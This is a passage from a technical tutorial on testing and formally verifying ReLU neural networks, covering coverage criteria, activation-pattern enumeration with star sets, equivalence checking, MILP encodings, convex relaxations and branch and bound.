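| Adversarial share of tests | MNIST, change up to 0.3 per pixel | CIFAR-10, change up to 0.3 per pixel | MNIST, up to 100 pixels | CIFAR-10, up to 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | too slow to run | too slow to run |
| Boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

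Some of these adversarial examples differed from the original by the smallest possible amount, a single pixel or one shade of grey. No criterion was consistently best, and for neuron coverage on MNIST the share fell by a factor of 26 when the measure of distance changed. The rows are also not strictly comparable, because the neuron coverage runs started from one image, whereas the others started from 1,000 and tested only some of the neurons.

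Sign-sign coverage did much better in the DeepCover experiments, where the tests for ten small MNIST networks covered between 86.7 and 100 per cent of neuron pairs. Between 5.8 and 18.9 per cent of the test pairs contained an adversarial example. Each LP took between half a second and a second on a laptop, so solving one for each of the 22,852 pairs in the network above would take about four and a half hours. Testing only the pairs with the ten largest weights into each neuron reduces the number to 3,020, and Sun and colleagues found that this gave similar coverage and a similar share of adversarial examples.

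Larger networks are much harder for the LP method. In *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021) report several runs on a FashionMNIST network with about 27,000 ReLUs. The method that changes single pixels took less than a minute to run 100 rounds, which raised neuron coverage from 36.5 to 56.9 per cent and produced 92 tests, four of them adversarial. With the LP method, they considered only the first layer of ReLUs. Ten rounds took up to 15 minutes, raised that layer's coverage from 37.5 to 37.8 per cent and found no adversarial examples. For sign-sign coverage, a typical LP had more than 100,000 constraints, and ten rounds covered 0.003 per cent of the pairs.

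### Does coverage find faults?

Coverage is useful in ordinary software because a test cannot reveal a bug in a line it never runs. But a neuron's weights contribute to the network's decisions on many inputs, so activating it on one input shows very little about the others. Even a test for every activation pattern would miss errors, since DeepCheck found correct and incorrect classifications with the same pattern.

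The adversarial examples in the tables don't show whether coverage helps. Adversarial examples are common close to ordinary images, so any method that makes many small changes will find some. A fair comparison would need a baseline that makes changes of the same size without a coverage target. Sun and colleagues ran a random baseline only for a different criterion, which measures how much the output can change relative to a change in the input. Around one MNIST image, the largest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23, while their directed search found a ratio of 10.38. This is good evidence that directed search can reach targets that random testing misses, but it doesn't show that neuron coverage is a worthwhile target.

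Li and colleagues reported in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural images are very sparse in it. They also found no significant correlation between coverage and the error rate on natural images, according to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a review of 89 papers by Guo, Tao and colleagues. Li and colleagues attributed the success of high-coverage tests mainly to the tools' search methods, which are designed to produce adversarial examples.

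Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested the premise more directly in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks*. They modified existing attack algorithms to also try to raise neuron coverage, then judged the resulting tests by how many defects they revealed, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes. Higher coverage went with fewer defects revealed, less natural images and more lopsided predictions, the opposite of what we would expect if coverage were a good target.

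Other studies reach similar conclusions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title. In later experiments reviewed by Guo and colleagues, retraining on inputs that raised coverage did not reliably make networks more robust, and ordinary gradient-based attacks found more errors than coverage-guided tools. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that some faulty behaviour was still undetected after neuron coverage had reached 100 per cent. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out a problem with using coverage to judge a set of test images, which is that a high score may only mean that they have the same biases as the training images.

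### Replies and newer criteria

These results may count mostly against weak criteria, but stronger criteria have not clearly solved the problem. The DeepCover paper calls neuron coverage too easy to satisfy, since a few training images can be enough, and offers sign-sign coverage as a stronger alternative. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), co-written by Youcheng Sun, the first author of both the DeepConcolic and DeepCover papers, compares several criteria and concludes that many of them respond neither to the variety of a test set nor to its ability to find defects. It proposes building new criteria from activation patterns that have a meaning, like the partial patterns in the previous section that guarantee a label.

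Another response is to measure how unusual a test is. Surprise coverage compares the neuron values that a test produces with those from the training data, and requires tests at every level of difference. One study that Guo and colleagues review used test sets of the same size with different shares of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage rose with that share, but neuron coverage did not. Neuron coverage rose instead with the number of classes in the test set, which hardly changed surprise coverage. A 2025 study found that some criteria correlate with errors, but that the correlation varies with the dataset, the size of the test set and the kind of image change.

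This evidence is strong enough to reject a high coverage score as a sign that a network is safe, but it is weaker on whether coverage can help choose tests. For deciding which images people should label first, one study found that the network's own uncertainty was a better guide than coverage, while another found that a form of surprise coverage beat both uncertainty and neuron-based criteria.

Many newer criteria use the word "path" differently from symbolic execution. For Guo and colleagues, a path is a chain of neurons through successive layers. An input runs through all these chains at once but has only one activation pattern. Of the criteria that use a feedforward network's internal values, they classify 35.4 per cent as path-based.

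The same survey describes concolic testing as a small branch of the field, which fuzzing now dominates. A fuzzer changes inputs by trial and error and keeps those that increase coverage. The reviewed work concentrates on small image networks. Of the 89 papers, 64 used MNIST, and large language models remain largely unexplored. In ReLU networks, the if-statements and path conditions are exact, so Guo and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that concolic testing suffers because networks lack explicit control flow, which makes the symbolic encoding ambiguous. The difficulty is choosing which of the many paths to examine.

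### Testing for a property instead of coverage

A concolic tester can also search for violations of a stated property, which avoids the question of whether coverage matters. Some later tools do this with PyCT, a concolic tester for Python programs. One of them, PyFair (2025), checks individual fairness, which requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race, get the same decision. The tool combines two copies of the network, one for each person, and looks for a path on which the decisions differ. Such a path gives a concrete example of discrimination. To prove that none exists, the tool has to account for every path that the two copies can take together, which is feasible only for small networks.

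## Enumerating every feasible activation pattern

To prove a property for every input in a set, one can find every activation pattern that occurs in the set and check the property on each pattern's polyhedron, where the network is a single affine function. This amounts to full symbolic execution, and the tree of paths is finite because a feedforward network has no loops.

*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as running the network on a set of inputs instead of a single one. The user supplies an input set and a set of unsafe outputs, both defined by linear inequalities. The algorithm then works through the network as follows.

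1. It applies the next layer's affine map to the whole set.
2. For each neuron in that layer, it finds out whether the pre-activation can be positive, negative or both.
3. If the pre-activation is never negative, the set stays as it is. If it is never positive, the neuron's value becomes zero throughout the set. If both signs occur, the algorithm splits the set where the pre-activation is zero and treats each half accordingly.
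4. When a piece has passed through the last layer, the algorithm checks whether it overlaps the unsafe set. An overlap gives a counterexample. If no piece overlaps, the property holds.

Each finished piece corresponds to one feasible pattern. The algorithm drops empty pieces as soon as they arise, so it does no further work on infeasible patterns.

### Star sets

The algorithm needs to store each set in a form that makes these steps fast. A plain list of inequalities is a poor choice, because applying a general affine map to it can require converting the inequalities into a list of corners and back. A five-dimensional box has 10 faces and 32 corners, but a 784-dimensional box has 1,568 faces and $2^{784}$ corners.

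A star set avoids the conversion by keeping the inequalities in terms of the original inputs. It consists of a centre $c$, a matrix of generators $G$, and a polytope $P$ defined by linear inequalities:

$$S = \{\, c + G\alpha \;:\; \alpha \in P \,\}.$$

If the algorithm starts with $c = 0$ and $G$ equal to the identity matrix, $\alpha$ is simply the network's input. Each operation on the set then takes little work:

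- The affine map $Wx + b$ changes $c$ to $Wc + b$ and $G$ to $WG$, and leaves $P$ alone.
- Switching neuron $i$ off sets entry $i$ of $c$ and row $i$ of $G$ to zero.
- Restricting the set to $x_i \ge 0$ adds one inequality to $P$, namely $G_i\alpha \ge -c_i$, where $G_i$ is row $i$ of $G$.

The star set therefore holds the same information as the symbolic state described earlier. $G$ and $c$ are the path's matrix and vector, and $P$ is the path condition together with the limits on the input. The slow step is determining a neuron's possible signs, which can require an LP solver to find the minimum and maximum of $c_i + G_i\alpha$ over $P$.

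*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared storing sets as ordinary polyhedra with storing them as star sets, using the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The polyhedron version timed out on most of the networks. With star sets, the tool settled one property for all 45 networks in 1,371 seconds, compared with 28,454 seconds for the SMT solver Reluplex.

### The four-ReLU example

For the four-ReLU network on the unit square, $P$ starts as $0 \le \alpha_1 \le 1$ and $0 \le \alpha_2 \le 1$. The first affine map sets $c$ to the first layer's biases and $G$ to its weights.

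The first two pre-activations are never negative, so they need no split. The third ranges from −1 to 1, so the algorithm splits the square into one half where $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \ge 1$ and another where $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 1$. In the second half, $h_3$ is off, and the last entry of $c$ and the last row of $G$ become zero.

The second affine map gives the same two formulas for $z_4$ as before, $\tfrac32 - \alpha_1 - \alpha_2$ on the first half and $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 - \tfrac12$ on the second. Both range from −1/2 to 1/2, so each half splits again. The four final pieces have the patterns found earlier, 1100, 1101, 1111 and 1110, and their largest outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 0 respectively.

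This proves, for instance, that the output always stays below 0.6. Interval arithmetic could not have proved it, since its upper bound for $z_4$ was 3/2. If the output must stay below 0.4, the pieces for 1101 and 1111 both overlap the unsafe set. The algorithm can stop at the first overlap and return one counterexample, or continue and return all of them, which form the band $0.9 \le x_1 + x_2 \le 1.1$. NNV can return this complete set when it uses exact star sets.

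### Half a million paths on a laptop

Bak and colleagues aimed to make enumeration faster without changing which paths it explores. They tested their method on ACAS Xu, whose designers had compressed a two-gigabyte table of advice into 45 small networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. They checked four properties on every network, for a total of 180 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case on a laptop.

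The algorithm can explore paths breadth-first, moving all the pieces forward together, or depth-first, following one piece to the output before returning to the others. Depth-first search finished about 120 cases and breadth-first search about 90, and the property was false in all the additional cases. Depth-first search can stop at the first bad output, whereas breadth-first search has to carry many pieces through the network before it reaches any output. When a property is true, both have to explore every path, and they took about the same time.

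Most of the other improvements reduce the number of linear programs. Their effect is clear in a case where the property holds, so that every version has to explore all the paths:

| Version, for property 1 on the first network | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Create both halves at each neuron and test whether either is empty | over 600 |
| Compute the minimum and maximum of each pre-activation instead | 399 |
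| Also keep one known point from each piece | 166 |
| Also try a fast approximate bound first | 159 |
| Also compute the bounds for a whole layer at once | 129 |
| Also tighten the approximation after each split | 50 |
| Also use 12 threads | 10 |

The known point already shows that one sign is possible, so if the pre-activation is positive there, the solver only has to check whether it can also be negative. The approximate bound comes from a zonotope, which is a star set whose $P$ is a box. The pre-activation's minimum and maximum over the zonotope are simple sums, so they need no solver. The zonotope does not account for the exact splits, so it may be larger than the real piece, but if it lies entirely on one side of zero, the real piece does too. Using both ideas brought the number of finished cases to about 145.

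With all the improvements, the tool finished all 180 cases, and the slowest took 408 seconds. No earlier method had verified all of them. In an earlier comparison, every tool ran out of memory or exceeded 55 minutes on one of the hardest cases, property 2 on the network labelled 4-2. This case has 484,555 paths. A single thread on the laptop explored them in 655 seconds, or about 740 paths per second, and a server with 48 cores took about 15 seconds.

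For another property, NNV and the improved tool each explored 338,600 paths, but NNV took 12,576 seconds and the improved tool took 88. Slow results from an early implementation are therefore weak evidence that enumeration itself is slow.

These counts are also far below the roughly 20 billion that the formula for random weights suggests for 300 ReLUs and five inputs, partly because most of the properties concern only a portion of the input space. Property 7 covers the whole space, and the tool explored hundreds of millions of paths over 99 minutes before it found a violation.

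The proofs depend on an LP solver that uses rounded arithmetic, and Bak and colleagues did not account for rounding errors. Their exact method became part of the tool nnenum, which added several levels of approximation and was still competing in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

### Reusing a list of patterns

A network's feasible activation patterns do not depend on the property being verified, so a tool can find them once and reuse the list for many properties. Böing, Howar and colleagues tried this in *Neural Network Verification with DSE* (2022), using dynamic symbolic execution, which includes concolic testing. They translated each network into a program and checked path conditions with an SMT solver. In their tests, only about 1 per cent of phase combinations were feasible.

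Their first network had 19 ReLUs and therefore 524,288 combinations. Writing out every path before checking any had not finished after five days. Checking after each layer took five hours, or 50 minutes in parallel. Early checks help because an infeasible partial pattern rules out every full pattern that begins with it. In the four-ReLU network, for example, the impossible first-layer pattern 001 eliminates both 0010 and 0011.

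Even the fastest of these runs was slow. One per cent of 524,288 is about 5,200 patterns, and Bak and colleagues explored almost a hundred times as many in 11 minutes on one thread. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that using a general-purpose solver loses much of the advantage of a network's simple structure. Böing and colleagues also call their implementation very unoptimised.

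They tested reuse on a second network, with 38 ReLUs, on a server with 72 processors:

| Task, 38 ReLUs | Time |
|---|---|
| Find all feasible patterns | 15 hours |
| Check one property on the list of patterns | 5 minutes 25 seconds |
| Check the same property with the SMT solver MathSAT, without a list | 43 minutes |
| Check the same property with the SMT solver Z3, without a list | 5.9 days |

The figure of 1 per cent can hardly apply to this network, because it would mean 2.7 billion feasible patterns, far too many to check in five and a half minutes.

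Compared with Z3, the list pays for itself on the first property. Compared with MathSAT, each check saves about 37.6 minutes, and the list took 900 minutes to produce, so it pays for itself after

$$\frac{900}{37.6} \approx 24 \text{ properties.}$$

This assumes that other properties take as long as the one tested. ACAS Xu originally came with only ten properties, so 24 is a lot. The calculation also counts waiting time rather than total computation. If a check on the list kept all 72 processors busy, it used 6.5 hours of processor time. If MathSAT needed only one processor for its 43 minutes, the list would never save computation, no matter how many properties one checked.

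### Storing the paths as a decision tree

Schlüter and colleagues keep the result of a full symbolic execution in what they call a typed affine decision structure. It is a decision tree with a linear inequality at each branching point and an affine function at each leaf. For the four-ReLU network on the unit square, the tree is:

```
x1 + x2 > 1 ?
    yes:  x1 + x2 < 3/2 ?
              yes:  3/2 - x1 - x2
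              no:   0
    no:   x1 + x2 > 1/2 ?
              yes:  x1 + x2 - 1/2
              no:   0
```

Two steps make the structure smaller without changing the function. One removes any test whose result already follows from the tests above it, which eliminates infeasible paths. The other merges parts that compute the same thing, such as the two leaves that return 0. Schlüter and Nolte's running example has two inputs and seven ReLUs, which give 128 combinations of phases, but its tree has only 13 leaves.

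A tree can also represent discontinuous functions, which a ReLU network cannot. With comparisons between the class scores added at its leaves, the tree describes exactly which inputs receive which label. An SMT-based verifier normally reports either that a property holds or that it fails, with one counterexample, whereas the tree describes every input that violates the property. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (2019) had earlier used a division into affine pieces for related purposes, including correcting trained networks.

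The drawback is that the tree can be exponentially larger than the network. Schlüter and Nolte say that exhaustive symbolic execution is almost always infeasible for networks of practical interest, and they propose partial trees as a remedy. Each unfinished leaf stores the affine function computed so far and the number of the next program statement. The user can then extend only the paths that matter for a particular question. The tree gives the exact output on finished paths, but the user can't conclude anything from it about the output on unfinished ones.

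### Proving that two networks agree

Engineers often compress a large network into a smaller one and then need to know whether the two still behave alike. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, use two definitions of equivalence. On a given input set, two networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs always differ by less than ε, and top-1 equivalent if they always give the highest score to the same class. Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as proving that a Boolean formula can never be true.

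The method first enumerates the pieces of one network. It then runs the second network on the inputs in each piece, splitting the piece further where necessary. Both networks are affine on every final piece, so a solver can find the largest difference between their outputs.

For example, this network has three ReLUs in a single layer:

$$\max(0, s - \tfrac12) - 2\max(0, s - 1) + \max(0, s - \tfrac32), \qquad s = x_1 + x_2.$$

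This network computes the same function as the four-ReLU network on the unit square. The first enumeration leaves four pieces, none of the new ReLUs splits them further, and the difference between the two networks' outputs is zero on each. The proof covers only the square. Outside it, at (2, −1), the four-ReLU network returns 3/2 and this one returns 1/2.

Small changes in the weights make the task harder. If the new network switched at 0.5001 instead of 0.5, the method would have to examine the thin piece between the two lines. Teuber and colleagues found that LP solvers can give erratic results on such pieces. In one case, the solver returned very different maximum values for the same problem, depending on what it had solved before. They therefore use exact arithmetic to confirm that a piece is empty before discarding it.

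Comparing the weights directly works better for networks that differ only by rounding. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) describes this approach, which passes bounds through two networks of equal depth in lockstep.

Exact enumeration worked for networks with larger differences, but it took 54,390 seconds in total on nine pairs. A version that approximated some splits took 1,553 seconds.

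Schlüter and colleagues compare two networks by subtracting their decision trees. They attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first and subtract the affine functions. The networks are equivalent exactly when the difference is zero everywhere. In the worst case, the number of regions in the new tree is the product of the numbers in the two original trees.

Schlüter and colleagues tried this on two small networks trained to approximate "exclusive or", a function of two inputs that is 1 at two opposite corners of the unit square and 0 at the other two. The difference tree was only about twice the size of the originals. The outputs differed by more than 0.3 in eight regions, all near the centre of the square. When they turned the outputs into labels, however, the networks agreed at the centre and disagreed along the borders between the classes, which the size of the largest difference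 alone would not have shown.

### What limits enumeration

Enumeration works best on networks with few inputs, such as those that control machines. *Hyperlyve* uses it to prove that a system always returns to its resting state. The proof requires a Lyapunov function, which is zero at rest, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. *Hyperlyve* trains a ReLU network as this function and then checks every activation region. The network is affine within each region, so checking the region's corners is enough to show that the function is positive. Its gradient is also constant there, so the system's own motion is the only nonlinear part of the check that the function never increases.

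The tool finds regions by crossing from one to the next through their shared faces, and it works on many regions in parallel. It enumerates regions more than 150 times as fast as competing tools. In an example network with two inputs and eight ReLUs, it found 16 regions, 10 of which violated a condition. The tool trains the network further on counterexamples from such regions and repeats the process until no counterexamples remain.

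The size of the input set can matter as much as the size of the network. If both inputs of the four-ReLU network range from 0 to 0.2, no neuron is unstable, so there is only one path. Extending the range to 0.4 gives two paths, extending it to 1 gives four, and the whole plane has 13. Teuber and colleagues likewise report that their method slows down as the input set grows, because it has to split more neurons.

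More inputs make the linear programs slower to solve and usually allow more patterns. Teuber and colleagues found that their LP solver was about ten times slower on networks with 64 inputs than on ACAS Xu networks, which have five. Their fastest practical version, which approximates some splits, was faster than a MILP-based method on all four pairs of ACAS Xu networks, but slower on four of the five pairs that classified 64-pixel images of digits.

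Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, had to reduce the number of inputs before they could apply decision trees to digit recognition. They first limited the tree to the neighbourhood of one image, then used principal component analysis, which describes images by the few directions in which they vary most. If the network still takes full images, the analysis can find errors but cannot prove robustness, because it ignores changes in all other directions. Training a network on the simplified inputs makes a proof possible but slightly lowers accuracy.

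Bak and colleagues ran their tool on image networks with hundreds of inputs and thousands of neurons, and it succeeded when the permitted change to the image was small enough. They still call enumeration the wrong approach for such networks because the number of paths quickly becomes too large.

Enumeration also explores every path even when a property is easy to prove. Property 1 of ACAS Xu requires one output to stay at or below 1,500, and on the first network this output never reaches 1. The exact method still took ten seconds with 12 threads to explore every path. Neurify, which uses rough bounds and splits only when they are too loose, took a tenth of a second.

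## Merging activation patterns instead of enumerating them

Neurify proved property 1 in a tenth of a second because it bounded the output over all activation patterns together instead of one at a time. This is the neural network version of path merging. With an exact merge, a solver must still determine the phase of each ReLU. An approximate merge covers both phases of a ReLU with one larger set, which is fast to compute but may be too imprecise to prove the property. The tools that now win verification competitions first merge everything approximately, then consider the two phases separately for individual neurons.

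### Merging paths in programs

Kuznetsov and colleagues illustrate exact merging with a program that sets x to 0 if its input X is negative and to 5 otherwise. One path ends in a state with X < 0 and x = 0, the other in a state with X ≥ 0 and x = 5. The merged state has the path condition "true" and the value x = ite(X < 0, 0, 5), where "ite" stands for if-then-else. Conventional static analysis, which examines a program without running it, merges more loosely and might record only that x lies between 0 and 5. This description is simpler, but it allows impossible values such as x = 3, which can cause false alarms.

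Exact merging causes no false alarms, but it can slow the solver down. The tool can evaluate a later test such as `x > 3` directly in the separate states, where x is a plain number, but it needs a solver call in the merged state. Kuznetsov and colleagues therefore merge two states only if the variables that differ between them seem unlikely to appear in many later solver queries. They ran their tool and KLEE for an hour on each of a set of Unix utilities. By their estimate, their tool explored up to $10^{11}$ times as many paths as KLEE, though it explored fewer on 14 programs.

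*Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014) presents MergePoint, a tool that switches between the two styles during a run. It builds one formula for all the paths through a stretch of simple code, and goes back to single paths when it reaches something hard to model, such as a call to the operating system. The later magazine version of the paper describes a seven-line program that counts the letter B in a string and has $2^{100}$ paths. KLEE and three other tools, one of which also merged states, failed to find the program's bug within an hour. MergePoint found it and covered every path in 47 seconds.

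In some ways, networks suit merging better than ordinary programs do. The two branches of a ReLU rejoin immediately, and the states differ in only one variable. After the third test in the four-ReLU network, the merged state simply has

$$h_3 = \mathrm{ite}(x_1 + x_2 > 1,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1,\; 0).$$

But $h_3$ feeds into the next layer's pre-activation, and in a fully connected network each neuron's output affects every test in later layers. By Kuznetsov and colleagues' criterion, the two states of a ReLU therefore look like poor candidates for an exact merge.

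### Leaving the phases to a solver

A MILP solver can handle the if-then-else if each unstable neuron gets an extra variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. Let $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ be lower and upper bounds on the neuron's pre-activation $z$. Four inequalities then describe the ReLU exactly:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l(1 - a).$$

If $a = 1$, the last inequality becomes $h \le z$. Together with $h \ge z$ this gives $h = z$, and $h \ge 0$ then rules out a negative $z$. If $a = 0$, the third inequality forces $h = 0$, and $h \ge z$ rules out a positive $z$. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake used this encoding to verify image classifiers in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2019).

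The four-ReLU network on the unit square needs two of these variables, one for $h_3$ and one for $h_4$. A network with 50 unstable neurons needs 50, even if it has $2^{50}$ feasible patterns. The formula stays short, but the solver still has to find values for the variables. It usually starts by letting each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program, and then fixes variables at 0 or 1 one by one as needed.

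*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) also delays the choice of phase, but does it by treating $z$ and $h$ as separate variables and at first ignoring the requirement that $h = \max(0, z)$. The solver finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, then looks for neurons that violate this requirement and corrects their values.

Suppose we want to know whether $y = h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$ can reach 0.9 on the unit square. The solver might start with the input (1, 1) and $h_3 = 0$, which gives $y = 2$. But $z_3$ is 1 there, so $h_3$ should be 1. The solver can repair this by lowering $z_3$ to 0, which moves the input to a point with $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, such as (1, 0). Now $h_3 = \max(0, z_3)$ holds and $y$ is 1, so the solver has found that the answer is yes without considering the two phases of $h_3$ separately. Reluplex splits on a neuron only after several repairs of that neuron have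 failed.

### Covering both phases with one convex set

Between $l$ and $u$, the graph of a ReLU consists of two line segments that meet at the origin. A convex relaxation replaces this bent graph by a convex set that contains it. Four choices are common:

- An interval records only that $0 \le h \le u$ and ignores how $h$ depends on $z$.
- A zonotope puts the graph inside a parallelogram. Its upper and lower edges are parallel lines of slope $u/(u-l)$, and the lower one passes through the origin.
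- Single linear bounds use one line above the graph and one below. The upper line joins the graph's two ends, and the lower line is $h \ge \lambda z$ for some slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
- The triangle keeps both pieces of the graph as lower bounds:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph. The MILP encoding gives the same triangle when $a$ can take any value between 0 and 1. Some value of $a$ then satisfies both the third and fourth inequalities exactly when $h$ is on or below the triangle's upper edge.

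The sum $y = h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$ shows how much the choice matters. On the unit square, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are stable, so $y = s - 2h_3$ with $s = x_1 + x_2$. The true maximum of $y$ is 1, reached on the line $s = 1$. Bounding $y$ from above requires a lower bound on $h_3$, whose pre-activation $s - 1$ ranges from −1 to 1.

| What the tool uses for h₃ | Resulting limit on y | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
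| Interval: h₃ ≥ 0, with h₁ and h₂ at most 1 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Line of slope 0: h₃ ≥ 0 | s | 2 |
| Line of slope 1: h₃ ≥ s − 1 | 2 − s | 2 |
| Line of slope 1/2: h₃ ≥ (s − 1)/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Zonotope: same lower line of slope 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle: h₃ ≥ 0 and h₃ ≥ s − 1 | the smaller of s and 2 − s | 1 |

With a single line of slope $\lambda$, the bound is the larger of $2\lambda$ and $2 - 2\lambda$, so only a slope of exactly 1/2 gives the true maximum. The triangle doesn't require choosing a slope, because an LP solver can use both lower edges at once. The zonotope also gives the true maximum here, because its slope, $u/(u-l)$, happens to be 1/2.

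Many tools still use single lines, because the calculation then only requires substitution. Starting from the output, the tool replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient, then replaces each pre-activation with its formula in terms of the previous layer. Once the tool has worked back through every layer, a linear function of the inputs is left. Maximizing this function over a box requires no solver, since each input takes its highest value if its coefficient is positive and its lowest if it is negative. The work consists of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly.

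The tool can also search for good slopes. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 and 2026 competitions, uses gradient ascent to adjust the slopes for the intermediate layers and the output together (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In the example, such a search would move $\lambda$ from 0 or 1 towards 1/2.

The intermediate layers matter because each relaxation depends on $l$ and $u$. For $h_4$, a triangle based on the interval bounds of −5/2 and 3/2 lets the output reach 1.125, even if the triangle for $h_3$ has already limited $y$ to 1. Triangles for the earlier neurons can establish the true range of the input to $h_4$, −1/2 to 1/2, which limits the output to its true maximum of 1/2. This proves, without splitting on any neuron, that the output stays below 0.6. The enumeration algorithm had to explore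 four patterns for the same property.

A relaxed bound can prove a property but cannot refute one. If the output had to stay below 0.4, an upper bound of 1/2 would neither prove nor refute the property, because the relaxation might include values that no real input produces. A tool therefore also runs the network on inputs that seem likely to violate the property. Here the input (0.5, 0.5) gives an output of exactly 1/2, which is a counterexample.

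### What separate triangles cannot express

The following function is zero for every $z$, because the two ReLUs together always reproduce $z$:

$$\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z) - z.$$

If $z$ ranges from −1 to 1, the triangles allow the function to reach 1/2. At $z = 0$, the linear program accepts 1/2 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second, because nothing connects their triangles. In general, if $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, each triangle is tallest at $z = 0$, where its height is $-ul/(u-l)$.

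Splitting on either neuron removes the error, because the sign of $z$ determines which ReLU is active. If $z \ge 0$, the first ReLU returns $z$ and the second returns 0, so the function is 0. If $z \le 0$, the first returns 0 and the second returns $-z$, so the function is again 0.

A relaxation that covers both neurons together avoids the split. If $p$ and $q$ are the outputs of the two ReLUs, the possible combinations $(z, p, q)$ lie on two line segments, one from (−1, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 0) and the other from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0). The smallest convex set that contains both segments is the triangle with these three points as corners. Everywhere on it $p - q = z$, which proves that the function is zero. It is difficult to decide which neurons to combine, since a layer of 256 neurons already contains 32,640 pairs, and the description of a joint set can grow very quickly with the number of neurons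 in it.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) examines how much tools could gain without such combinations. It shows that many existing methods are versions of one linear program that treats each ReLU separately, so none can give a better bound than that program's exact solution. Computing this solution for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 took more than 22 years of processor time, but it did not significantly narrow the gap between the robustness that the faster methods could prove and the robustness that attacks had not disproved. To close this gap, a tool must consider several neurons jointly or split into cases.

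### Undoing the merge with branch and bound

Branch and bound combines relaxation with case splits. It goes through these steps:

1. Compute a relaxed bound on the output for all inputs and all patterns together. If the bound proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
3. Compute a new bound for each subproblem, and discard it if the bound proves the property there.
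4. Repeat from step 2 for the remaining subproblems, and stop if a concrete input turns out to violate the property.

Each subproblem is a partial activation pattern. In the worst case, the tool fixes every unstable neuron and so enumerates patterns. How close it comes to this depends on both the property and the network.

For example, the sum of 20 copies of the function above, each with its own input between −1 and 1, is always zero. The triangles allow each copy to contribute 1/2, so the first bound is 10. Each split on a new copy lowers the bound by 1/2.

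| Claim about the sum | Splits needed in each subproblem | Subproblems at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Below 5.1 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Below 0.1 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

Exact enumeration would explore the same 1,048,576 patterns for each of the three claims. Branch and bound needs that many subproblems only for the tightest claim, and adding the equation $p - q = z$ for each copy would reduce that number to one.

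Choosing the right neuron to split on can save a lot of work. With a lower line of slope 0 for $h_3$, the upper bound on $y$ was 2. Splitting on $h_3$ makes the true maximum of $y$ easy to compute on each side, while splitting on $h_4$ doesn't help bound $y$. Tools therefore estimate how much each split would improve the bound, or try a few splits before choosing one.

For networks with few inputs, a verifier can instead divide the input box into smaller boxes. This shrinks the range of every pre-activation at once and may make many neurons stable. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, usually splits on inputs for small networks and on neurons for larger ReLU networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits on both at the same time.

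### Split constraints, cuts and learned clauses

A split helps only if the bound calculation uses it. Suppose a tool splits on $h_3$ to bound $y$. On the side where $h_3$ is on, $y = 2 - s$ and $s \ge 1$, so $y$ is at most 1. But simple substitution maximises $2 - s$ over the whole square, where it reaches 2 at (0, 0). The same happens on the other side, where $y = s$ also reaches 2 over the whole square. The split has doubled the number of subproblems without improving either bound.

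Wang, Zhang and colleagues solved this problem in *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which supplies the β in α,β-CROWN. They add a multiple of the split constraint to the function they are bounding. On the side with $s \ge 1$, the term $\beta(s - 1)$ cannot be negative for any $\beta \ge 0$, so

$$y \;\le\; 2 - s + \beta(s - 1).$$

For $\beta = 1$, the right-hand side is 1 for every input in the square. On the other side, adding $\beta(1 - s)$ has the same effect. The tool searches for good values of β with gradient methods, as it does for the slopes, and can process many subproblems at once on a GPU.

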